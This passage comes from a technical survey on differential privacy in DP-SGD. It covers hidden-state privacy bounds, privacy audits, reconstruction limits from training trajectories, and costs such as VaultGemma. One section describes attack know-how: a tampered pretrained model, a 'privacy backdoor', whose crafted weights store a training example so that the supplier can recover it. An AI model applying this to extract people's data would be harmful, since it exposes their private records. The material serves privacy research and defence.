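$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient, and $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. The proof discards everything before the last $\bar T$ steps, because at that point two runs can be at most $D$ apart, however much their data differed until then. Ignoring constants, the last $\bar T$ noisy gradients contribute $\alpha L^2 \bar T/(n^2\sigma^2)$ to the privacy loss, and hiding the distance $D$ over those steps adds $\alpha D^2/(\eta^2\sigma^2\bar T)$. The first term grows with $\bar T$ and the second shrinks, and they are equal at $\bar T = nD/(L\eta)$.

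Training can take very long to reach this threshold. With 10,000 examples, $D = L = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 100,000 steps, or 1,000 epochs with batches of 100. Altschuler and Talwar also constructed losses that reach the bound up to a constant factor. So before the threshold, secrecy can improve the worst-case guarantee for random batches by at most a constant factor.

The threshold comes much sooner if the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some $m > 0$ in every direction. The threshold is then roughly $1/(\eta m)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the same example with $m = 0.1$, that is 100 steps. Weight decay makes a convex loss strongly convex. If the learning rate shrinks during training, the privacy loss keeps growing after the threshold, but more slowly.

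### A loss that stores the whole run

A neural network's loss has many valleys, so it isn't convex. If the target's gradient pushes the weights over the ridge between two valleys, later steps can move the two runs further apart. Altschuler and Talwar thought that proving a bound without convexity would require new techniques, if such a bound holds at all.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, showed that no such improvement can hold for every loss. In his counterexample, the model has a single weight, and the loss makes that weight record the run. Someone who saw every iterate could calculate how much more likely each step was with the target than without it. The best possible test adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The gradients of Annamalai's loss compute the same sum and store the running total in the weight's higher digits.

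Suppose the sampling rate is 0.1, $\sigma = 1$ and the weight is 230.7. The 230 represents a running total of 0.23, and the remaining 0.7 is the latest noisy observation. That observation adds about 0.022 to the total, which the formula rounds up to 0.03 and stores as 30. The next step therefore replaces the 0.7 with a new noisy observation and brings the stored part to 260. The noise is rarely large enough to change the tens digit. The update is split among the ordinary examples, so each contributes only a tiny gradient that clipping doesn't affect.

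Annamalai tested this with 10 billion ordinary examples, all zeros, and a target equal to 1. He trained 5,000 times with the target and 5,000 times without it. The $\varepsilon$ he measured from the final weight alone matched the proven limits of 1, 2, 4 and 10, both for 100 steps at a sampling rate of 0.1 and for 1,024 steps at 0.01. A few measurements came out slightly above the proven limit because he didn't use confidence intervals. A practical network is unlikely to have such a loss by accident, and Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary losses can leak as much.

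### Audits with crafted gradients

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, asked how much the final weights of ordinary networks can reveal about the strongest possible target. Before training starts, their adversary chooses a gradient that has the maximum length, $C$, and lies entirely along one weight. After training, the adversary checks how far that weight has moved from its starting value. The adversary knows the batches but does not need the intermediate models for either step.

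They trained 5,000 models for each audit and compared three schedules with the same proven guarantee. Each schedule inserted the crafted gradient 250 times:

| Crafted gradient inserted | Total steps | Result from the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 250 | Matches the proven $\varepsilon$ |
| At every 5th step | 1,250 | Falls short of it |
| At every 25th step | 6,250 | Falls further short |

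For the two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, almost any weight worked, because the other examples spread their gradients over a huge number of weights. A network with only 68 weights was harder to audit, so the adversary had to simulate the training and pick the weight that moved least.

The linear calculation predicts this pattern. When the crafted gradient is inserted at every step, hiding the intermediate models adds no protection. When it is inserted at every $k$-th step, the final weight also contains the noise from the steps in between, which reduces the separation by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, or about 2.2 for $k = 5$ and 5 for $k = 25$. The proven bound can't rely on this extra noise, because in principle the crafted gradient could change later gradients to preserve its effect.

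Cebere and colleagues then built a loss intended to do this. The adversary inserts one crafted gradient at the first step of a one-weight model. After that, the other examples move the weight as far as clipping allows, in one direction if the weight is above $C/2$ and in the other if it is below. A batch of $B$ examples can move the weight by up to $BC$, while the noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$, so the result depends on how $B$ compares with $\sigma$. With large batches, the final weight after 25 steps leaked as much as the weight after the first step. With small batches, the leakage fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

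Their small-batch result suggests that hiding the intermediate models does help in some non-convex problems, though less than in convex ones, where the effect of a single early contribution fades towards zero. Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes large batches, so it misses this case. The result is also a problem for a form of machine unlearning that tries to delete a person's data by continuing to train with noise, because some trace of the data may never fade in a non-convex model.

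### Tampered pretrained models

These audits insert gradients directly, which an outsider usually can't do. But the supplier of a pretrained model can make an ordinary-looking example produce nearly the same gradient. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes such an attack. Cebere and colleagues explain that it uses an architecture and starting weights that keep the gradient of a well-chosen input almost entirely along one weight throughout training.

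A similar trick can store a copy of an example in a neuron when training adds no noise. Suppose inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, and the supplier gives one ReLU neuron the weights $(1, 1)$ and bias $-1$. The input $(0.9, 0.4)$ activates it, with an output of 0.3. The supplier has also made the next layer's weights very large, so the resulting training step changes the neuron's weights by $(-4.5, -2)$ and its bias by $-5$. The neuron now has weights $(-3.5, -1)$ and bias $-6$, so no input can activate it again and later steps don't change it. The supplier can then compare the final model with the original and divide the weight changes by the bias change to recover $(0.9, 0.4)$.

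In this case the final model still contains one step of the trajectory, so deleting the checkpoints doesn't help. DP-SGD would clip the huge gradient and add noise, but the supplier would still know where to look for what remains. Anyone who fine-tunes an untrusted model should therefore rely only on the proven $\varepsilon$ and not assume that the final weights reveal less. However, Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that such an example could also control the other examples' gradients, as their worst-case loss does.

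### Estimating leakage from ordinary final models

Steinke and colleagues propose a rough estimate for the ordinary case. They calculate what the final model would leak if the loss were linear, then use that number for neural networks. Under this assumption, only the target's total contribution matters. With $T$ steps and a sampling rate of $q$, the adversary has to distinguish

$$\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T) \quad\text{from}\quad \mathrm{Binomial}(T, q) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T),$$

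where the binomial term is the number of batches that include the target.

Detecting whether a target example was used can be much harder from the final model alone than from the full trajectory. In an extreme case, training runs for 10,000 steps with $\sigma = 0.2$ and uses the target only once. The target's contribution is five times the standard deviation of the noise in that step, while the largest of 10,000 noise values is usually about four times the standard deviation, so an observer of every step would probably notice it. In the final total, the noise from all the steps has accumulated, and the contribution is a twentieth of its standard deviation.

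Steinke and colleagues compared their estimate with attacks on final models. For each CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained 512 networks with the target and 512 without. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model, on a dataset of conversations:

| Model | Batch size | Proven $\varepsilon$ | Linear estimate | Measured $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
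| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches made the proven guarantee much worse but barely changed the estimate, the measured leakage or the quality of the models. Steinke and colleagues conclude that the large batches that developers now use for private training may not be needed for privacy.

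The measured values are probably too low, because a stronger attack could reveal more leakage. For Gemma 2, the targets were tokens that didn't occur in the dataset, and Steinke and colleagues left the search for better ones to later work. When they gave the adversary a crafted gradient and a dataset whose other gradients were all zero, the measured leakage came close to the linear estimate. According to Annamalai and colleagues, audits of DP-SGD that are both efficient and tight are still not possible, even for strong adversaries.

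The linear estimate isn't a proven limit either. Steinke and colleagues give several counterexamples:

- A penalty on large weights can erase the previous weights at each step, so that the final model depends on one step alone. For some settings, a single step leaks more than the estimate for the whole run.
- A milder penalty only partly erases them. With three steps, $q = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the true $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.274, while the estimate is 2.222. Across a wider range of settings, the excess over the largest estimate for any number of steps up to $T$ was never more than 3%.
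- An artificial penalty can copy the history of the run into separate weights, which makes the final model nearly as revealing as the trajectory.
- A malicious dataset and a specially designed nonlinear model can do the same without any penalty. In tests, the leakage from the final model matched the proven bound for all the iterates.

The mild penalty resembles ordinary weight decay, but its effect is tiny. The last two make the estimate badly wrong, but both need a design nobody would choose for normal training. The estimate is therefore useful for predicting the result of an audit, but it doesn't protect against someone who can tamper with the model or the data.

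### Guarantees without convexity

Theorists have proved limits for non-convex losses by adding other conditions. In *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) assume neither convexity nor smoothness for a version of DP-SGD that forces the weights back into a bounded region after each step. They also analyse a version that uses regularisation instead. Cebere and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic for large networks, because they require either a bounded, convex region or strong enough weight decay.

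A limit on privacy loss is easy to prove in a bounded region. Two runs are never more than $D$ apart, so the noise in the last step always hides some of the difference between them. But if $D$ is 10 and that noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the runs can be 1,000 standard deviations apart, and the resulting guarantee is worthless. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) therefore sets the goal of a bound better than both this simple argument and the usual sum over steps. Its result still assumes a bounded region, and if the loss isn't smooth, the gradient must at least be Hölder continuous, which limits how abruptly it can change.

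These theorems are consistent with Annamalai's counterexample. His loss function has to store a growing total at a scale larger than the noise, and a bounded region eventually runs out of room for it, though a short run may end long before then.

More recent work extends the theory without removing its main restrictions. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) proves a privacy bound for methods that estimate the direction of each step from loss values instead of calculating gradients, again in a bounded region. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) assumes a bounded region and smooth losses. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) studies linear regression. None of these papers gives a better guarantee for an ordinary neural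 network trained without such restrictions.

For such a network, the proven $\varepsilon$ remains the only worst-case guarantee, whether or not the intermediate models are secret. The final model probably leaks much less in typical cases, and a developer who relies on that has a reason to protect the checkpoints. In the Gemma 2 run with batches of 512, the linear estimate for the final model was 6. If the intermediate models leaked, that estimate would no longer apply, leaving only the proven bound of 26, which allows an output to be about 200 billion times as likely with a person's record as without it.

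## What limits can be proved on reconstruction from a full trajectory?

Differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ of 26 places almost no limit on membership inference. It can still rule out many reconstructions, because recognising a record takes far less information than recovering an unknown one. Theorists have used this difference to prove limits that hold for every possible attack, including attacks by someone who sees all the iterates, but only for training with added noise.

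### Why noiseless training has no general limit

Suppose an informed adversary, who knows every training record except the target, has narrowed the target down to two candidates. If training involves no randomness, the adversary can run it once with each candidate and check which run reproduces the observed weights. Balle and colleagues point out that this is why only randomised training can usefully satisfy differential privacy.

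Ordinary training involves randomness in the initial weights and the choice of batches, but the trajectory exposes much of it. Balle and colleagues' attack on finished models failed when they withheld the initial weights from it. A full-trajectory adversary always has those weights, because they are the first iterate.

Balle and colleagues show that the informed adversary can calculate the target exactly from the final weights of a linear, ridge or logistic regression, without a trajectory or a list of candidates. The gradients of all the examples sum to zero at the optimum, so the target's gradient is minus the sum of the others. In the earlier regression with three examples, the first two gradients sum to $(4/9, 4/9)$ at the final weights, so the third must be $-\frac{4}{9}(1, 1)$. The adversary can work out the direction of the third input from this gradient, and could also work out its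 size if the model had an intercept.

Full-batch training hid those three examples from an observer who knew none of them. But this protection depended on the particular model and on what the observer didn't know, so it doesn't guarantee protection in other runs.

### Why preventing reconstruction can take less noise

Balle and colleagues defined reconstruction robustness to express limits of this kind. Let $\pi$ be a probability distribution that describes what the adversary knows about the target $Z$ in advance, let $\ell$ measure the reconstruction error, and let $\eta$ be the largest error that counts as a success. A training procedure $M$ is reconstruction robust, with success probability at most $p$, if every attack $R$ and every set $D_-$ of other records satisfy

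$$\Pr\big[\ell\big(Z,\, R(M(D_- \cup \{Z\}))\big) \le \eta\big] \le p.$$

The output of $M$ can be the final model or the whole trajectory. The limit depends on $\kappa$, the success rate of the best guess that ignores this output. If $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private, then

$$p \le \kappa e^{\varepsilon} + \delta.$$

If training had left out the target, the output would be independent of $Z$, and no attack could succeed with probability above $\kappa$. Adding the target can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus $\delta$.

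If a photograph shows a car whose number plate has four unknown digits, $\kappa$ is 1 in 10,000. At $\varepsilon = 8$, ignoring $\delta$, an attacker could read the plate at most 30% of the time. For a random ten-digit phone number, the limit is about 3 in 10 million. At the same $\varepsilon$, an attacker could be 99.97% sure that a record was in the training data.

The more uncertain the adversary is at the start, the larger the $\varepsilon$ that still gives protection. If the adversary knows only that the target is a vector of $d$ numbers with length at most 1, any guess is within $\frac{1}{2}$ of the target with probability at most $2^{-d}$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the limit on the adversary's probability of success stays negligible until $\varepsilon$ approaches 543. This calculation is a poor basis for choosing $\varepsilon$, because real digits are much more predictable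 than it assumes.

With only two equally likely candidates, $\kappa$ is $\frac{1}{2}$ and the limit is useless once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.7. Balle and colleagues also proved a converse result, that a training procedure must be differentially private if it is sufficiently robust to exact reconstruction for every pair of candidates, with suitable prior probabilities. Reconstruction is therefore easier to prevent only when the adversary starts with many possibilities.

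Levi and Dagan's conversion of membership tests into reconstruction attacks is consistent with this. The conversion needs a test with extremely few false positives, and pure differential privacy limits any test's true-positive rate to $e^\varepsilon$ times its false-positive rate. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a test with one false positive in ten billion could identify at most 3 in 10 million members. But they also prove that noise can't always prevent reconstruction without making learning worse. In a standard class of convex problems, any algorithm that learns well on every distribution is open to an efficient attack that recovers a constant fraction of the training points on some of those distributions. This holds even when the number of possible records is exponentially large, though the attack relies on the records falling into a manageable number of categories.

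### A bound that real attacks nearly reach

The formula with $e^\varepsilon$ uses only the final privacy guarantee. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) derives a tighter limit from the noise and batches behind that guarantee. It assumes an informed adversary who sees every noisy gradient.

They first compared this adversary with one who had only the finished model, using 1,000 targets each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and full-batch DP-SGD. The finished-model attack trained a network to turn weights into images. The observer subtracted the known examples' clipped gradients from each step and searched for one image whose gradients matched what remained across all the steps. At large $\varepsilon$, the observer's error was orders of magnitude smaller. This advantage was much bigger than the one Nasr and colleagues found for membership inference,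 but it appeared where the noise was weak. The observer's attack began to work well at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

This attack used almost no prior knowledge of the target. To find the limit for a better-informed adversary, Hayes and colleagues compared two distributions, one for the noisy observations when the target is absent and one for when it is present. In the first case, the outcomes that lead an attacker to the right answer have a total probability of at most $\kappa$. The bound is the highest probability that any set of outcomes of that size can have in the second case. When every batch includes the target, this becomes

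$$p \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $T = 100$ and $\sigma = 10$, the second term is 1. An adversary with ten equally likely candidates can then pick the right one at most 39% of the time, and one with a million candidates at most about once in 11,500 attempts.

Random batches make the bound harder to calculate, because the target could have been in any combination of steps. Hayes and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They generate many runs of pure noise and calculate how much more likely each would be with the target present. They then add up the largest of these ratios, taking a fraction $\kappa$ of them, and divide by the total number of runs.

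Their best attack is simpler than the earlier image search. For each candidate on a list, the adversary computes the clipped gradient that candidate would have produced at each step, takes its inner product with the observed gradient (after subtracting the known examples' contributions), and adds up the results. The adversary then picks the candidate with the highest total. For random batches, the adversary adds up only the largest $qT$ inner products, since the target was in roughly that many batches.

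On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a pretrained network and a newly trained last layer, this attack came very close to the bound for ten candidates at $\varepsilon = 1$, 10 and 100. An earlier bound from Balle and colleagues did not rule out guaranteed success at $\varepsilon = 10$ or 100. For MNIST, the new bound stayed fairly tight for up to about 1,000 candidates when $\varepsilon$ was below 10, and the gap widened beyond that. The bound is therefore both an upper limit and a realistic estimate of what an informed observer could do with a shortlist.

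The same $\varepsilon$ doesn't always give the same protection. Hayes and colleagues trained for 100 steps with different sampling rates, each time adjusting the noise to reach $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. With ten candidates, blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time:

| Chance that an example is in a batch | Upper bound on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
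| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

This is probably because, with such a small $\delta$, rare and unusually revealing runs determine $\varepsilon$, whereas picking one of ten candidates depends more on typical runs. A developer who cares mainly about reconstruction should therefore calculate that risk directly.

### Limits on the size of the error

A success threshold suits a phone number, but a reconstructed face may be harmful even when blurred, so it is more useful there to know how large the error must be. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer et al., 2022) derives two lower limits on the mean squared error. For a secret between 0 and 100, and a privacy loss of 2 measured by Rényi divergence of order 2, the first limit is 391, which corresponds to an error of almost 20 in the original units. The second uses Fisher information, which measures how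 sharply the distribution of outputs changes when the record changes slightly. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information matrix for a record of $d$ numbers, the mean squared error per number is at least $d/\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I})$. This second limit is tighter in practice and gives a separate estimate for each person, which the developer must keep secret because it depends on that person's data.

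Both of these simple forms apply only to unbiased attackers, whose guesses average out to the truth whatever the truth is. A sensible attacker is biased towards likely answers. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to assume an unbiased attacker. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, pixels ranged from 0 to 1 and a mean squared error of 1 represented perfect privacy. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel, without using the model, would give an error of at most 0.25.

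### Counting the leaked information

Bourne and Allison avoid the problem by limiting how much information the trajectory contains about the target. Theirs is an informed full-trajectory adversary who also knows the distribution that the records came from. They define the leakage as the mutual information

$$\gamma = I(x_i;\, \theta_{0:T} \mid X^{-i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the target, $\theta_{0:T}$ the trajectory and $X^{-i}$ the other records. This is the average reduction in the adversary's uncertainty about the target from seeing the trajectory. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

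The leakage adds up exactly over the steps:

$$\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(x_i;\, \theta_t \mid \theta_{0:t-1}, X^{-i}).$$

Each term counts only what a step adds to the steps before it. The initial weights contribute nothing, as long as the developer chose them without using the data. At each later step, the adversary can subtract the other examples' gradients, which leaves at most the target's clipped gradient plus noise. If the target is in the batch with probability $q$, the step leaks no more than

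$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((1-q)\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2) + q\,\mathcal{N}(1,\sigma^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A developer can calculate this before training, because it doesn't depend on the architecture, the number of weights or the learning rate.

For full-batch training, $q = 1$ and the expression becomes $1/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. One step with $\sigma = 1$ therefore leaks at most 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. A hundred steps with $\sigma = 10$ have the same bound, since $100/200 = 0.5$.

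Random batches greatly reduce the leakage. In one of Bourne and Allison's runs, the network trained for 4,400 steps with $\sigma = 1.147$, and each example had a 2.3% chance of being in each batch. The limit on the leakage was 1.8 bits. If every batch had included the target, the same formula would give about 2,400 bits.

### From bits to unavoidable error

Rate–distortion theory, which engineers use to study data compression, connects information to error. If someone has only a few bits about a quantity, there is a limit to how accurately they can estimate it, however cleverly they use those bits. For a single number with a Gaussian distribution, each bit can at best halve the typical error:

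$$\frac{\text{root-mean-square error of any attack}}{\text{root-mean-square error of the best blind guess}} \ge 2^{-\gamma}.$$

With the 0.5 nats from the example, the ratio can't fall below $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. Suppose the secret is a patient's weight, and weights in the population have a standard deviation of 15 kg. An attacker who guesses the average is typically wrong by 15 kg. No attack on the trajectory can reduce that error below about 9.1 kg, averaged over patients, whether training took one step with $\sigma = 1$ or a hundred steps with $\sigma = 10$.

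The limit is fairly close to what an attacker could achieve. If the gradient were the patient's standardised weight, and clipping had no effect, the noise after either run would be as large as the natural variation between patients. The best estimate would then have a ratio of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, which corresponds to a typical error of 10.6 kg.

When a secret consists of several independent numbers, the same bits have to cover all of them. With $m$ equally variable Gaussian numbers, the limit on the ratio becomes $2^{-\gamma/m}$, so two numbers raise it from 0.61 to 0.78. Images contain thousands of numbers, but neighbouring pixels are similar, so much of an image is predictable from the rest. The limit for images therefore depends on their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are:

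$$\text{mean squared error} \ge \frac{m}{2\pi e}\, 2^{2(h-\gamma)/m} - m s^2.$$

Here $h$ is the differential entropy of the image after adding a little Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$. This noise is used only in the proof. It is needed because pixel values are whole numbers, for which differential entropy isn't defined. The last term removes the noise's contribution exactly.

The true entropy of photographs is unknown, so Bourne and Allison use a sample of images to estimate a lower bound on it with 95% confidence. Because estimating the entropy of a whole image at once would give a very weak bound, they rotate the data so that each new coordinate mixes all the pixels, split the coordinates into blocks of at most 32, and average the limits for the blocks. This preserves the total squared error, but the proof must assume that every block receives all the leaked bits.

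The same method works if the error is measured on one region of a picture, on a coarse version of it, or with LPIPS, the perceptual measure, rather than over every pixel. Only the entropy and the blind guess change, since the leakage stays the same.

### What the limits come to for image classifiers

Bourne and Allison calculated the limits for DP-SGD on four image datasets. A ratio of 1 means that the trajectory doesn't help at all compared with guessing the average image:

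| $\varepsilon$ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | ImageNette (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.865 |
| 4 | 0.845 | 0.815 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| 8 | 0.754 | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.683 |
| 16 | 0.556 | 0.523 | 0.513 | 0.445 |
| 32 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing the average CelebA face gives a typical error of 69 grey levels per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. An observer of the whole run must have an average error of at least 48 at $\varepsilon = 8$, and at least 36 at $\varepsilon = 16$. The perceptual limits for CelebA are higher, at 0.801 and 0.588. At $\varepsilon = 16$ the classifier was 96.1% accurate, one point below a model trained without privacy, though it only had to predict whether a face was labelled male.

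A limit of zero can result from having too small a sample, so it doesn't show that an attacker can reconstruct the images. A sample of $n$ images can't give a positive limit once the leakage exceeds $\log_2 n$ bits, however varied the images are. For the 44,000 faces in the CelebA sample, this threshold is 15.4 bits. The leakage was 13.3 bits at $\varepsilon = 32$ and 33.2 bits at $\varepsilon = 64$, so the limit at $\varepsilon = 64$ had to be zero. A larger sample might still show some protection at $\varepsilon = 64$.

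These results also confirm that $\varepsilon$ predicts reconstruction only imprecisely. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the leakage was 1.8 bits for CelebA but 2.1 bits for ImageNette, where training took fewer steps and used larger batches relative to the size of the dataset.

### One step against a hundred

To test the limits, Bourne and Allison attacked a deliberately leaky model, a single linear layer whose gradient is the input image itself. The adversary had a large collection of similar images that didn't include the target, weighted each by how well it explained the noisy updates, and returned their weighted average. One version of the attack saw a single full-batch step. The other saw 100 steps in which the target had a 2% chance of being in each batch, with the noise set to give the same leakage limit:

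| Leakage limit | 0.72 bits | 2.89 bits | 8.01 bits | 72.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.848 | 0.620 |
| MNIST, 100 steps | 1.006 | 0.984 | 0.921 | 0.690 |
| MNIST, proven minimum | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.397 | 0 |
| CelebA, one step | 0.920 | 0.884 | 0.768 | 0.707 |
| CelebA, 100 steps | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.840 | 0.725 |
| CelebA, proven minimum | 0.789 | 0.628 | 0.373 | 0 |

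No average error fell below its limit. The 100-step run was harder to attack because the adversary didn't know which steps had used the target. Because the loss was linear, a hundred full-batch steps with ten times the noise would have revealed exactly as much as the single step.

The attacks also stayed well above the limits. To find out why, Bourne and Allison replaced training with a release designed to help an attacker. This release, the number of the closest match among $2^R$ representative images, leaks at most $R$ bits. With 8 bits on MNIST, an attacker reached a ratio of 0.69, compared with 0.85 for the DP-SGD step. Bits from a noisy gradient are less useful because they are spread over every direction of the image. Most of the remaining gap, from 0.69 down to the limit of 0.40, came from counting all the leaked bits against every block. At 72 bits on CelebA, the attack itself was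 the obstacle, because no average of other people's faces gets very close to a new one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit applies to the average error over people, so an attacker may do better on some people. At 0.72 bits or less, between 9% and 40% of the targets in these tests had errors below the limit. Some records are also easy to guess from the distribution alone.

The proof assumes that the records are independent. Several photographs of one person would break this assumption, because the others would help to reconstruct the target. Removing duplicates would also break it, as would preparing the data with statistics from the whole training set, such as an average image. The proof allows the adversary to know everything about the population but nothing else about the target, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who already has half of the target image.

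The leakage limit also assumes that the batches stay secret. In the 4,400-step run, the target was in about 100 batches. An adversary with the batch lists could ignore the other steps, which would raise the limit from 1.8 bits to about 55, far beyond the point where the CelebA bound reaches zero. The limit also grows with repeated runs on the same data. If a developer tried 20 learning rates and an adversary watched every run, it would be 20 times as high.

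The limit still holds for someone who has only the final model, but it is probably much too loose. Bourne and Allison leave to future work a tighter limit for the case where the intermediate iterates are not released.

### Bounds for other attacks and weaker adversaries

Some developers worry less about a whole record than about one fact in it. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, derived formulas for an attacker who sees all the intermediate weights. For membership inference, the attacker's advantage over guessing is at most about

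$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{q\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function. With 5,000 steps, $\sigma = 1$ and $q = 0.00035$, the advantage is 0.02, so the attacker guesses correctly at most 51% of the time. The formula approximates a mixture of many Gaussians with a single one, and Cherubin and colleagues advise against using it when $\sigma$ is below 1.

For attribute inference, no general formula can improve on the membership limit, because changing one attribute could in principle reverse the whole clipped gradient. Cherubin and colleagues therefore measure how much the gradient changes with the attribute during training. This gives a tighter limit on real data, but publishing that limit could reveal who was in the dataset. They also tried and failed to derive tighter limits for attackers who see only the final weights.

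Mukherjee and Lokam (2023), in *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning*, asked how many independently trained models an informed adversary needs. For a secret with range $D$, a target error of $\beta$ and $\delta = 0$, the answer is at least

$$\frac{\ln(D^2/\beta^2)}{\ln\big((e^\varepsilon+1)/2\big)},$$

up to a constant factor. Finding an age between 0 and 100 to within a year takes about 15 models at $\varepsilon = 1$ by this formula, but only one or two at $\varepsilon = 8$. Each model here is the output of a complete run, so the result is about a developer who retrains on the same data, and not about the number of steps in a trajectory.

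Most of these limits assume an adversary who knows all the other records, which is rarely realistic. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) defines reconstruction for adversaries who know only some of them. According to Bourne and Allison, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) bound how many of several unknown records an adversary can recover at once, while Guerra-Balboa and colleagues (2026) give the adversary extra information about the target. Both analyses concern the final output. Of the guarantees that Bourne and Allison compare, only the one by Bhowmick and colleagues (2018) covers an adversary who sees every update but doesn't know the other records. It applies to local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds noise before sending anything, not to DP-SGD on a central dataset.

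## Which defences work against an observer of every step?

Someone who sees a thousand training steps can average out random noise and compare sums that differ by one person's data, so a defence that works against one step may fail against the whole run. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers the whole run, but only against observers who never see the gradients without the added noise.

### Who has to add the noise

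In federated learning, the server can add noise to the sum of the clients' updates before it sends out the next global model. This method, called central noise, protects each client from the other clients and from anyone who later downloads the model. It can't protect clients from the server, which has already received their exact updates.

With local noise, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it, but all this noise accumulates in the sum. If each of 100 clients needs noise with a standard deviation of 10 to hide its update, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 100. A trusted server could instead add noise with a standard deviation of 10 once, to the sum.

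Clients can also add the noise themselves. If each of the 100 adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the sum has the required standard deviation of 10. Each update on its own is then almost unprotected, so the clients must also use secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes a mechanism of this kind by Kairouz and colleagues, in which clients add whole-number noise locally. The mechanism relies on most clients being honest. If half of them tell the server what noise they added, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of only about 7.

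Evidence still builds up over training. When a client takes part in every round, a run four times as long needs about twice the noise for the same protection. But the developer can calculate the total evidence before training starts and choose the noise accordingly.

### What private training costs

The largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy in 2025 was VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters. Google's VaultGemma Team reports in *VaultGemma* (2025) that $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The noise added at each step does not grow with the number of sequences in the batch, so the team diluted it by using batches of about 518,000 sequences. Each batch held roughly 530 million tokens, about 250 times as many as in a Pythia step. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. Google Research's announcement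 of the model, *VaultGemma*, adds that the noise makes training less stable.

| Benchmark score | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma Team estimates the gap at about five years of progress. Some of the gap may not be due to privacy, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. However, a test with about a million training passages found no memorised text in VaultGemma, while every non-private Gemma model had some.

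The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so it is weaker for a person whose details appear in several. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the accounting treats each copy as a separate record. For someone whose details appear in seven sequences, $\varepsilon$ could be as high as 14, which allows an output to be about 1.2 million times as likely with those sequences as without them.

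Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model is cheaper, but it leaves the pretraining data unprotected. It also has a cost that the usual measures can miss. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. They then had it write articles on the same topics and checked each claim against the original:

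| Share of claims that were correct | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
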